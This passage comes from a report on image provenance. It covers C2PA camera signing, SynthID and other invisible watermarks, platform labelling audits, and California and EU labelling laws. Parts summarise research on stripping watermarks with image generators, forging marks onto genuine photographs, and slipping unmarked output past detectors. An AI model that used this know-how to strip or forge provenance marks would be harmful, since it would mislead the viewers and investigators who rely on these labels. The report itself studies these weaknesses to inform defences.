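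The researchers tested Scoop on 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes. It detected 94.81 per cent of the recaptures on an iPhone 14 Pro and 74.03 per cent on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. The reported false alarm rate was 17.78 per cent on the Samsung and as low as 0.02 per cent on the iPhone. The iPhone figure is puzzling, because a single false alarm among 44 scenes would be more than 2 per cent. It may be an error, or the rate may have been calculated from something smaller than whole scenes.

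False alarms matter a lot if recaptures are rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 signed photographs are actually pictures of a screen. At the Samsung's rates, Scoop would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 176 of the 990 ordinary photographs. About 96 per cent of its warnings would be false, and viewers would probably soon ignore them.

Even a perfect depth sensor would miss some fakes. A doctored contract displayed on a screen would pass because a real contract is also flat, and a 3D-printed model would pass because it has the right depth. The phones' sensors reached only about eight metres, so they could not detect a large projection further away, although the researchers think the cost of very large screens would deter most people.

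*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) calls photographing a generated picture a potential major flaw in signed capture. It proposes either adding depth data to the provenance record or training AI models to recognise the faint traces that screens, prints and projections leave. Recognising a screen may prove easier than recognising every kind of AI-generated picture, because the task is narrower. C2PA cameras can already store the distances their autofocus measures, as heise online notes, much like the focusing distance Friedman wanted to record in 1993.

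The same commentator thinks the threat is exaggerated, because a complete record also includes who took the picture, where and when. If an unknown person in a German village photographs the American president on a monitor, few people will believe the result. A well-known agency photographer outside the White House is much more credible. This is a good argument for news agencies, and it resembles the old reliance on a witness who vouched for the picture. It is weaker for an anonymous bystander, and it depends on trustworthy location data, which the Pixel 10 Pro did not provide in Golaszewski and colleagues' test. Photographers would also have to reveal the details that might put them in danger.

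In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro (Apple, 2026). Most C2PA cameras sign a picture after their software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the software can substitute another picture before it is signed. In Apple's mode, the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture. Apple's servers then turn this "secure digital negative", as Apple calls it, into a viewable picture and sign that picture. Apple chose not to identify the photographer, so every picture gets the same Apple signature and an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from one phone.

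Apple also records evidence of when a picture was taken. The phone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes and another soon after each capture, and both go into the signed data. If the picture of the bridge contains tokens from 2:02 and 2:11, the photographer must have taken it between those times. The earlier token did not exist before 2:02, so an older picture could not contain it.

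None of this stops someone from photographing a screen. Buchanan predicted before the launch that Apple's control of its own hardware might push attackers towards this method, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the objection soon afterwards. Apple runs a secret AI check for signs of fraud in the raw sensor data, but Gregory notes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the check looks for photographed screens. Gregory, who has worked on trusted camera apps for human rights groups for more than a decade and was briefed by Apple, otherwise considers the system the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality.

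### Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints together

A better camera also doesn't help once a picture has lost its signed record. Young and colleagues at Microsoft examine how signed records, watermarks and fingerprints could make up for one another's weaknesses.

In one favoured approach, the software that makes a picture attaches a signed manifest of the picture's history and stores a copy online. It also hides a watermark in the picture with an identification number for finding that copy, so the watermark does not need to contain the whole history. If someone uploads the picture to a site that removes the manifest, a detector can still read the number, fetch the stored copy and check its signature.

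Software can also find the stored record using a fingerprint, a "soft" hash that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. It computes the fingerprint from any copy and searches a database for the closest match, so nothing needs to be hidden in the picture. But two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and searching an enormous database takes a lot of computing. Young and colleagues therefore recommend fingerprints only for manual investigation of important cases. The NSA guidance is more favourable and includes fingerprints, along with watermarks, under the term Durable Content Credentials.

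Young and colleagues propose showing the public only what they call high-confidence results. A picture would qualify if it carried a valid manifest or a watermark that led to one. Investigators could see weaker evidence, such as a fingerprint match, but ordinary viewers would either not see it or see it clearly marked as less certain. This would spare people many doubtful answers but leave them with no answer for many pictures.

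Even an accurate result can mislead. If someone uses an AI tool to tidy a patch of sky in a genuine photograph of police beating a protester, the new manifest correctly records that AI modified the picture, but a viewer who sees only that notice may dismiss the beating as fake. Young and colleagues suggest that checking sites show which area changed, with small copies of the earlier versions where possible, so that a viewer could see that the police and the protester were in the original.

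Combining the methods protects mainly against the loss of a record. It would not have helped with Horshack's pug, because a watermark would have led the viewer back to the same false record with the same valid signature. The combination therefore suits AI companies better than camera makers, because a company that generates pictures on its own servers can keep the private key there, whereas a camera maker has to sell the key inside the camera. Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible for pictures from a conventional offline camera, and that manufacturers need to build secure hardware into their devices. Until they do, the photographs that people most want to use as evidence will have weaker guarantees than pictures that companies openly declare to be AI-generated.

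## Invisible watermarks, 2023 to 2026

Unlike an attached record, a watermark can survive a screenshot, because it consists of small changes to the image itself. Google DeepMind announced a watermarking system called SynthID in August 2023, at first for a limited group of customers using Google's image generator, Imagen. By October 2026 more than 180 billion pieces of content carried the mark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), and OpenAI and Nvidia had adopted it too.

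### Hiding a pattern in the pixels

A very simple watermark might use a secret list of 10,000 pairs of pixels. In each pair, a program makes the first pixel one step brighter and the second one step darker on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small to see. In an unmarked picture, the first pixel is brighter than the second about as often as it is darker, so the differences average about zero. The watermark raises this average to about 2. If the difference typically varies by 40 from pair to pair, the average of 10,000 pairs will vary by only about 0.4, so an average of 2 is very unlikely to be chance.

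A plain screenshot preserves nearly all of this pattern. Compression does more damage because it discards fine detail that people can't see, and cropping or resizing moves pixels away from the positions the detector checks. A practical watermark has to withstand all of these changes.

SynthID uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. An encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder looks for it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains them. The encoder marks a picture, the training program makes an everyday change such as cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to tell it apart from unmarked pictures changed in similar ways. A limit on how much the encoder may change the picture keeps the pattern invisible. The team checked this by comparing marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming to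 pick out the marked one only about as often as they would by guessing.

*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google leaves nearly uniform images and some flat-coloured logos unmarked because they have too little detail to hide a pattern in.

The decoder produces a score for whether a mark is present and, separately, a message called the payload. In the version for partner companies, the payload can hold 136 bits, enough to identify which company's system made the picture. The decoder can still detect a mark when the payload is too damaged to read.

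SynthID adds its mark to finished pictures, so one encoder can serve all of Google's image generators. Other schemes add the mark during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so these schemes put a pattern in the starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern in it.

### A detector that counts bits

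Suppose a generator hides the same 100-bit message in every picture, and the detector declares a mark present if at least 70 bits match. In an unmarked picture, each bit the detector reads is like a coin toss, so about 50 will match. Roughly 4 in 100,000 unmarked pictures would reach 70 matches by chance and be wrongly identified as marked.

In an undamaged marked picture, nearly all the bits match. If heavy editing reduces the chance of reading each bit correctly to 60 per cent, about 60 bits will match, and only 2.5 per cent of marked pictures will reach the 70 needed for detection. The detector will miss the rest, although they still contain traces of the mark.

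Lowering the threshold to 60 bits would catch about 54 per cent of the damaged pictures, but it would also flag about 2.8 per cent of unmarked ones, some 700 times as many as before. If the message and the damage stay the same, the designer can miss fewer marks only by accepting more false alarms.

A longer message would help. With 1,000 bits and a threshold of 560 matching bits, the detector would catch more than 99 per cent of marked pictures whose bits are read with the same 60 per cent accuracy, and wrongly flag fewer than 1 unmarked picture in 10,000. But the extra bits have to fit into the same picture, which makes the mark either more visible or more fragile.

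The coin-toss calculation may also underestimate false alarms because, as Gowal and colleagues point out, the bits read from a picture usually do not behave like fair coin tosses. Google instead sets its threshold by running the detector on pictures that it knows are unmarked. Suppose it uses 9,999 of them, and four score at least as high as a new picture. Counting the new picture too, that is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent. If Google tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector reports a mark. It can make a similar comparison with marked pictures and decline to answer in doubtful cases.

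Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about a million of them.

### Everyday edits and deliberate removal

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, including crops, compression, colour filters and overlaid text. They set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent. The detector found 99.98 per cent of the marks when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72 per cent when every edit was at its most severe. The best competing system found 90.62 and 83.37 per cent in the same two tests. SynthID found 98.06 per cent in the hardest test, which combined several severe edits.

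These are Google's measurements of its own product, but other researchers found similar resilience in Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. To simulate sharing by screenshot, Nemecek, He and colleagues shrank, compressed and re-enlarged 500 watermarked images (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). The detector still read at least 90.6 per cent of the bits in every image.

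Unlike people who make such edits, the attacker in *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is trying to destroy the mark. This attacker can't use the detector and doesn't know how the watermark works, but has a freely available image generator. Most of the stronger attack methods compared in the paper use such a generator to rebuild the picture so that it looks much the same but loses the hidden pattern.

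They made 20 pictures with Imagen, applied nine removal methods to each, and asked Google's assistant Gemini to check for SynthID. Gemini found no mark in any picture after eight of the methods, but found it in all 20 after the weakest, which rebuilds the picture with a fairly simple kind of network. Google had tested SynthID against this type of attack. The two papers are therefore consistent, because SynthID withstands the edits and weak attacks it was built for, but not stronger ones.

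Twenty pictures is a small sample, but a cautious estimate from 20 successes out of 20 still puts the success rate at about 86 per cent or higher. The result may not last, because Google can update the decoder to recognise marks after new kinds of attack, but it can't strengthen the marks in pictures already in circulation.

Cao and colleagues also attacked eight other schemes that hide multi-bit messages. The average share of bits that the detectors read correctly fell from 99.81 to 53.14 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This average slightly overstates the removal, because one detector still read about 65 per cent of its bits correctly, while two others pulled the average down by reading about 42 per cent. A score well below 50 per cent can mean that the attack reversed some bits instead of erasing them, and a detector could exploit that.

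The attacked pictures scored well on automatic measures of quality, but Gowal and colleagues found that these measures correlate poorly with what people notice. Some of the damage may therefore be visible, although viewers without the original cannot compare the two. Speed is unlikely to limit the new attack, since its fastest version took half a second per picture on a data-centre processor.

A public detector could make attacks even easier, because an attacker can keep altering a picture and checking it until the result changes. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public. Google opened SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access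 and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the tool bars bulk queries, which makes repeated testing harder. That restriction would not have stopped the attacks that Cao and colleagues tested, because none of them needed the detector.

### Forged marks

An attacker can also put a generator's watermark on a picture that the generator did not make. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with only one marked picture and no knowledge of the watermarking system. The method worked against a variety of schemes that, like SynthID, mark finished pictures.

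Marks in the starting noise are vulnerable to forgery. *Reject and Report* (2026) explains that anyone who can run the generation process backwards can recover the patterned noise, just as the detector does. According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), an attacker can then transfer the pattern to an existing picture or generate a new one that contains it. The attacker may have to use a substitute for the company's own generator, and *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that the resulting distortion limits how faithful the forgeries can be.

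When photographs are used as evidence, the most harmful forgery would be an AI watermark copied onto a genuine photograph, because anyone it incriminated could cite the detector's result to dismiss the photograph as fake. *Reject and Report* includes an example on a real photograph from a US military archive, and proposes a watermark designed to expose this kind of copying.

Google trains SynthID to fit each pattern to its picture, so a pattern copied from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest checking a marked picture against stored fingerprints of the pictures the generator made. Their experiments cover everyday edits, and their paper gives no success rate for either defence.

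### Pictures that never had a mark

Google's servers add the watermark to pictures from its online image generator before sending them, so the user never has an unmarked copy. A person who downloads a generator and runs it at home controls every step, so they can turn off watermarking if it runs separately. Nemecek and colleagues did this with the generator Stable Diffusion XL so that their test pictures would contain only the watermark they were studying.

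Developers can make the mark harder to avoid by training the generator itself to produce it. But the user has the whole model and can retrain it or replace the part that produces the mark. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a provider's other controls, its rules and usage logs, do not carry over to a copy running on someone else's computer.

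If a detector finds no mark, the picture may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no mark, or from one whose mark the detector cannot read. Someone may also have removed or damaged the mark. A positive result is much more informative. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that since August 2026 Google has let users turn off the visible mark on its AI pictures while keeping SynthID in them. People who see such a picture get no warning unless they check it.

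### When the signature and the watermark conflict

In March 2026 Nemecek and colleagues showed that one file can have a valid C2PA signature implying human work and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. They made 500 AI images, added Pixel Seal's 256-bit watermark, and signed each image twice, with a different record each time. In the honest record they disclosed that an AI model had created the image, while in the misleading one they listed only an edit in a photo program and left out the field for the image's source. The C2PA standard allows this omission, so they did not have to break any cryptography.

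They then gave one of the images to the public Content Credentials checking site. The site labelled the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. Its only warning was about the researchers' home-made certificate, and a certificate from a trusted authority would not have triggered it. The site did not check for the watermark.

This could happen without any intention to deceive. Someone might generate a picture, trim it in a program that supports C2PA, and export it with a signed record that lists only the trim. The standard does not require the program to look for an existing watermark before signing the record.

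The researchers propose that checkers read both signals and compare them. The possible results are:

| Signed record | AI watermark | What the checker should report |
|---|---|---|
| None or invalid | Not found | Origin unknown |
| None or invalid | Found | Mark of an AI system, no reliable signed history |
| Valid | Not found | Signed history and name of the signer |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Both signals indicate AI |
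| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The signals conflict |

Their program sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survived these changes, because sorting is automatic once the program has read both signals. They controlled both the signing and the detection, used only one watermark, and tested no signed photographs from cameras.

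They call a file with conflicting signals an "authenticated fake". The term was accurate in their experiment because they had generated every picture themselves, but a public checker should not assume that such a file is fake. The signature covers the pixels, so the watermark must have been there when someone last signed the file. The signer may have passed off an AI picture as human work, or forged a watermark on a genuine photograph before signing it. A photographer may also have used an AI tool on a small part of a real picture, since SynthID marks edited pictures as well as fully generated ones.

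The checker should therefore report the conflict without choosing between the signals. It should name the signer, list the recorded edits and identify the AI system whose watermark it found. An investigator could then ask the signer for the original file. But if an attacker removes the watermark before signing, the checker will find only a valid signature and report no conflict.

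## Platforms, publishers and labelling laws, 2023 to 2026

A checking site helps only people who are suspicious enough to upload a picture to it. Most people see pictures and videos in a social media feed, so they learn about a signature or watermark only if the platform reads it and shows them a notice. In 2024 Meta, LinkedIn and Google said they would help users recognise AI-generated content. Journalists have since tested the platforms by posting AI-generated pictures and counting how many got a label. California and the European Union have made some of the promised measures compulsory.

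### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to make a clip of a bridge collapsing in a flood, then posts it on a social network with no wish to hide where it came from. Viewers will see an AI label only if the generator writes a signal into the file, the signal survives the upload, and the platform reads it and displays the label where people will look.

Some generators never add the signal. A person who runs a downloaded model can turn the marking off, and large companies do not always add it either. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai service, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

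The record is next at risk during upload. A platform usually converts a video into several versions, which breaks the original signature. To keep the record valid, the platform would have to sign a new manifest, which is much more work than discarding the record.

A platform can also read the record before the conversion, label the clip, and then discard the record. Its own users see the label, but if someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the new copy has no record. A watermark would probably survive the conversion, but the next platform needs the matching detector to find it.

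Even a record that survives may go unread, because AI companies store the same information in different places. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, explained this in a commentary on Indicator's results (IPTC (2026)). Meta AI notes that a picture is AI-generated in an ordinary metadata field. OpenAI and Google put the note inside a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the specification. As far as IPTC could tell, these three platforms each looked in only some of the places:

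| Platform | OpenAI's manifest | Google's manifest | Meta AI's metadata field |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Read | Not read |
| Pinterest | Read | Not read | Read |
| Instagram | Not read | Not read | Read for some images |

IPTC recommends that every generator use both methods, so that a platform that checks only one place still finds the note.

Finally, a platform may read the signal but not show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, found that Instagram's AI label did not appear on its website and often appeared in the app only after a second click. On TikTok, uploaders' own disclosures were often buried in a long list of hashtags.

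These losses compound. If each of the four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 per cent of clips (0.8⁴) would reach viewers with a visible label.

### Posting AI pictures and counting the labels

For its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators, and the only AI videos TikTok labelled were from its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

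The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month, uploading one video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to find the notice.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent.

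LinkedIn and Pinterest probably tied because each failed to read one company's format. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest missed Google's output. If the test pictures were divided evenly between the three companies, a platform that recognised only two companies' pictures would score 67 per cent. The failures would then have nothing to do with how realistic the pictures were.

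Between the audits, Google became more consistent in adding C2PA data, and every platform except Instagram increased the share it labelled. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. The percentages are not strictly comparable, though, because the audits used different mixes of tools. In both audits, labelling also depended on more than the image itself, and Indicator found in March that even the device used for the upload made a difference.

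These tests are a best case for the platforms, because Indicator used well-known generators and did not try to prevent labelling. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no signal.

Stanusch and colleagues, who work with the research group AI Forensics, looked instead at what users were likely to come across. In June 2025 they examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and about half of those were labelled. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, three of which were labelled.

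The researchers had to judge for themselves which posts contained AI imagery, and they would have missed some convincing fakes. Those fakes must have been unlabelled, because a label would have identified them. The share of AI posts with labels was therefore probably lower than the researchers reported.

### Content Credentials on news sites

News publishers have the most to gain from showing where their pictures come from, but very few of the pictures on their sites carry a signed record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports an automated check of 6,845 web images up to July 2026. Only 15 (0.22 per cent) had a C2PA manifest. Four of these came from IPTC's own website, and most of the others came from news sites in countries including Kazakhstan, Chad and Japan.

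OpenAI had signed six of the pictures, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, although a picture signed by Adobe's software might contain an earlier manifest from a camera. A reader who found a credential on one of these news sites was therefore more likely to learn that a picture came from an AI company's tool than that a camera had recorded it.

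Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another was invalid because the file had changed after signing. IPTC notes that such changes typically happen when a content delivery network, the servers that send a website's files to readers, recompresses the picture. A newspaper can therefore invalidate its own signature without noticing.

The count does not measure how many other pictures once had a manifest and lost it. Only about one picture in 450 had a manifest, so the absence of one is no reason for suspicion. The share had risen from 0.09 per cent in May, but with so few pictures the rise may mean little.

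### Detectors for the public

When a platform shows no label, a suspicious viewer can still try the AI company's own detector, if there is one. On 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union began to require companies to make their output detectable. That month Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a study of 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney, TikTok and two makers of AI audio. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector.

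The study included 243 tests. Of the six companies with detectors, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. This is a poor result, because each company knows exactly what its own mark looks like.

Indicator called the missing detectors a "seeming contravention" of the law, but it chose the companies using outside estimates of their traffic, so the rules may not have covered all of them. The situation has changed since August. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October, and California now lets a company send users to another organisation's tool, as long as that tool can read the company's marks.

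### What the laws require

The Californian and European laws take effect in stages and place duties on different companies:

| Date | Law | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | Makers of AI generators | Put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of new AI generators | Mark output so that machines can detect it |
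| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Tell viewers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of generators already on the market before August | Mark output so that machines can detect it |
| 1 January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance data, and do not knowingly strip it |
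| 1 January 2027 | California AI Transparency Act | Websites that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer generators that lack the hidden disclosure |
| 1 January 2028 | California AI Transparency Act | Camera and phone makers | Add provenance data by default on new devices |

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sums up the state's plan as labelling all AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently. Labelling real content will take much longer, because the 2028 rule applies only to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from that year, and people will keep using older phones and cameras for years afterwards.

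According to *August Is Upon Us* (Watson, 2026), an EU amending law in force since 27 July gave existing systems four extra months to meet the marking rule, a period that ended on 2 December. A company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

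The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June to explain how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, 2026). Only 82 of them signed the section that commits them to building a detector, according to Indicator.

Article 50 does not apply to a platform that merely distributes AI content. The earlier Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one way to do so. California's more specific platform rules cover social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. A newspaper's own website does not seem to be covered, so the law would not require it to keep the credentials on its photographs.

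China and India go further on visible labels. Since September 2025, China has required both a visible notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden notice and tell users whether a post is AI-generated or only suspected to be. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging the labels. India amended its rules in February 2026 to require prominent labels on synthetic pictures and videos. Large platforms there must ask uploaders to declare such content and then check the declarations.

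### California's September amendments

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 and AB 2713, which amend the California law. His office announced a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark" (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). This apparently refers to AB 2713, but the bill's ban is narrower than that phrase suggests, and most of it was already in a law passed in 2025.

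The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), forbids a large platform to "knowingly strip" provenance data or a digital signature, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. The earlier law covered content uploaded to or distributed by a platform, and AB 2713 adds content downloaded from it. It would therefore apply to a platform that uses provenance data to label an image but removes the data from downloaded copies, though it does not apply to a user who takes a screenshot.

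The ban is also limited to data in a format that complies with or works with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. A company's private watermark may not qualify, although the governor's announcement mentioned watermarks and not signed records.

AB 2713 began as an attempt to address piracy. The 2025 law let a platform meet its duty to show provenance data by offering users a copy of the picture or video with the data attached, and copyright owners privately objected. Under the new text, a platform can offer the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to other content. That format also makes it harder to reuse genuine provenance data in a forgery.

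SB 1000, which amended California's AI transparency law, took effect immediately. The original law applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, but the amendment removed this threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The hidden disclosure must now follow recognised industry standards. Without this rule, a company could have complied by using a mark that no platform had a duty to read.

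The amendment also removed the law's only requirement about visible marks on pictures, which was that AI companies offer users the option of adding a visible notice. The bill's author, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that any unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible notice remained the easiest way for people to tell quickly where content came from, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

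Becker's argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because from January 2027 platforms will have to show users which content is AI-generated, and some AI content will still appear without a notice. SB 1000 changes where people see the notice. A notice in the platform's interface is harder for an uploader to crop out, but the notice does not stay with the picture when somebody copies it to another site.

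The penalties are small for a large company. The bill sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation (bill text in CalMatters, 2026). One continuous violation would cost a company about $1.8 million a year, although a court might count several violations on the same day.

### Films and other evident fiction

A rule requiring visible labels on all realistic AI pictures would apply to film scenes that nobody mistakes for news. The law firm Covington, writing about the European Commission's draft guidelines, notes that a picture can be a deepfake under the EU's AI Act even if nobody meant to deceive anyone, so the film-maker's intent does not solve this problem.

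Article 50 of the EU AI Act relaxes the disclosure duty for deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The maker must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. According to a Mondaq article on the draft, the word "evidently" suggests that an ambiguous work does not qualify. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, also about the draft, explains that people must be able to recognise the work's character from its format, context and what audiences expect.

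Méliès's vanishing lady would pass this test easily. His coronation of Edward VII is a harder case, since it copied a real ceremony and some showmen passed off his other reconstructions as real. If a studio used AI today to make President Kennedy speak new lines in *Forrest Gump*, the film would probably pass, and the studio would not have to put a label over his image. But a clip of the scene posted on its own lacks the title, credits and story that make the fiction evident. The duty to disclose falls on whoever used the AI system, so the person who posts the clip may not have to add anything.

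The EU's separate rule on machine-readable marks has its own exception for film-making. The European Commission says AI output used only within a closed production process needs no mark unless it is the final output. A generated sketch for a set would be exempt, but a generated shot that reaches the screen would probably need a mark.

For advertisements, the guidelines make a distinction much like Chief Justice Warren's in the Rapid Shave case. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, an AI-generated picture that could mislead people about a product's appearance or use is a deepfake. A picture of a real product in front of an AI-generated background is not a deepfake unless the background misleads people about the product. New York has a stricter rule for advertisements with AI-generated performers. Since June 2026, according to Watson, anyone who produces such an advertisement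 there has had to disclose conspicuously that the performer is AI-generated, whereas Norway's law on retouched bodies does not cover such performers.

In response to concerns from the video game industry, California originally exempted any service that provided only video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences" not made by users. An early version of SB 1000 would have limited the exemption to games that could not produce highly realistic content, but by June 2026 Becker had dropped that change after negotiations with the industry. The final law kept the exemption for all video games not made by users but removed it for television, streaming, films and interactive experiences.

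The law probably matters less to film studios than it appears to. It regulates companies that make AI generators available to the public, and a finished film is not a generator. The companies most affected are likely to be those that offer something in between, such as a streaming service that generates new scenes for each viewer. The required disclosure is also hidden, so it cannot interrupt a story. But from 2027, if a studio posts a trailer containing marked AI shots, the platform may tell viewers about them, and the rules on what platforms must display make no exception for evident fiction.

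### A name in the file

Stripping provenance data can protect people, though most of these laws treat it as a fault to correct. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary film-maker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country, without realising that the software will attach her account details to every file she exports.

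Later she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. The file includes her name, a feature she could have switched off only in an advanced settings panel she had never opened.

The film-maker is hypothetical, and the C2PA standard does not require a signer to include a person's name. The risk comes from the software's default settings and from users not knowing what a record contains. WITNESS, which generally supports AI transparency rules, warns that information other than names can also put people at risk. A government could combine the times, locations and device details in months of published pictures to work out an activist photographer's movements, even if no single file revealed much. It could also, without changing the standard, require journalists to register their identity before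 their work could carry a valid credential.

California's law protects against this in part. A company's checking tool may not reveal personal information in a file unless the person concerned has agreed, and platforms do not have to keep or display such information. But the platforms' exception refers only to their duties to detect and display provenance data. The ban on stripping that data is in a separate clause, which also covers digital signatures. The law defines these as identifying "the user or entity" behind a statement. A platform that wants to protect an uploader may therefore be unsure whether it can remove a signature that contains her name.

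A safer design would leave names out unless users chose to add them, and would show users the whole record before each export. The film-maker would then have seen her name before sending the clip.

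## What viewers notice and how they use labels

Platforms would have little need to label AI-generated pictures if people could recognise them by eye. Researchers tested this ability repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, mostly with generators released within the previous few years. Others have measured what viewers do when a label appears.

### Telling generated pictures from recorded ones

In most of the recent experiments, each person judges a series of photographs or short clips, half of them recorded and half generated, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

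The studies tested different kinds of images. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used five-second clips of one person speaking, because such footage suits disinformation. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used everyday scenes, and *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) used film, historical and nature clips. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed people in a laboratory videos of simple physical events, such as juice pouring into a glass. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used still photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of a dented car or spoiled food.

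| Experiment | Generators | People | Correct answers (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and LTX 2.3 | About 118 | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 973 | 62% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 87 | 60% |
| Tan and colleagues | Six, including Gemini-3-Pro-Image and GPT-Image-1.5 | 136 | 65% |
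| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 40 | 78% |

These averages hide large differences between generators. In the test of photographs, people recognised 93 per cent of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus as AI-generated, but only 48.5 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator whose pictures are harder to recognise, so the average understates the risk to viewers.

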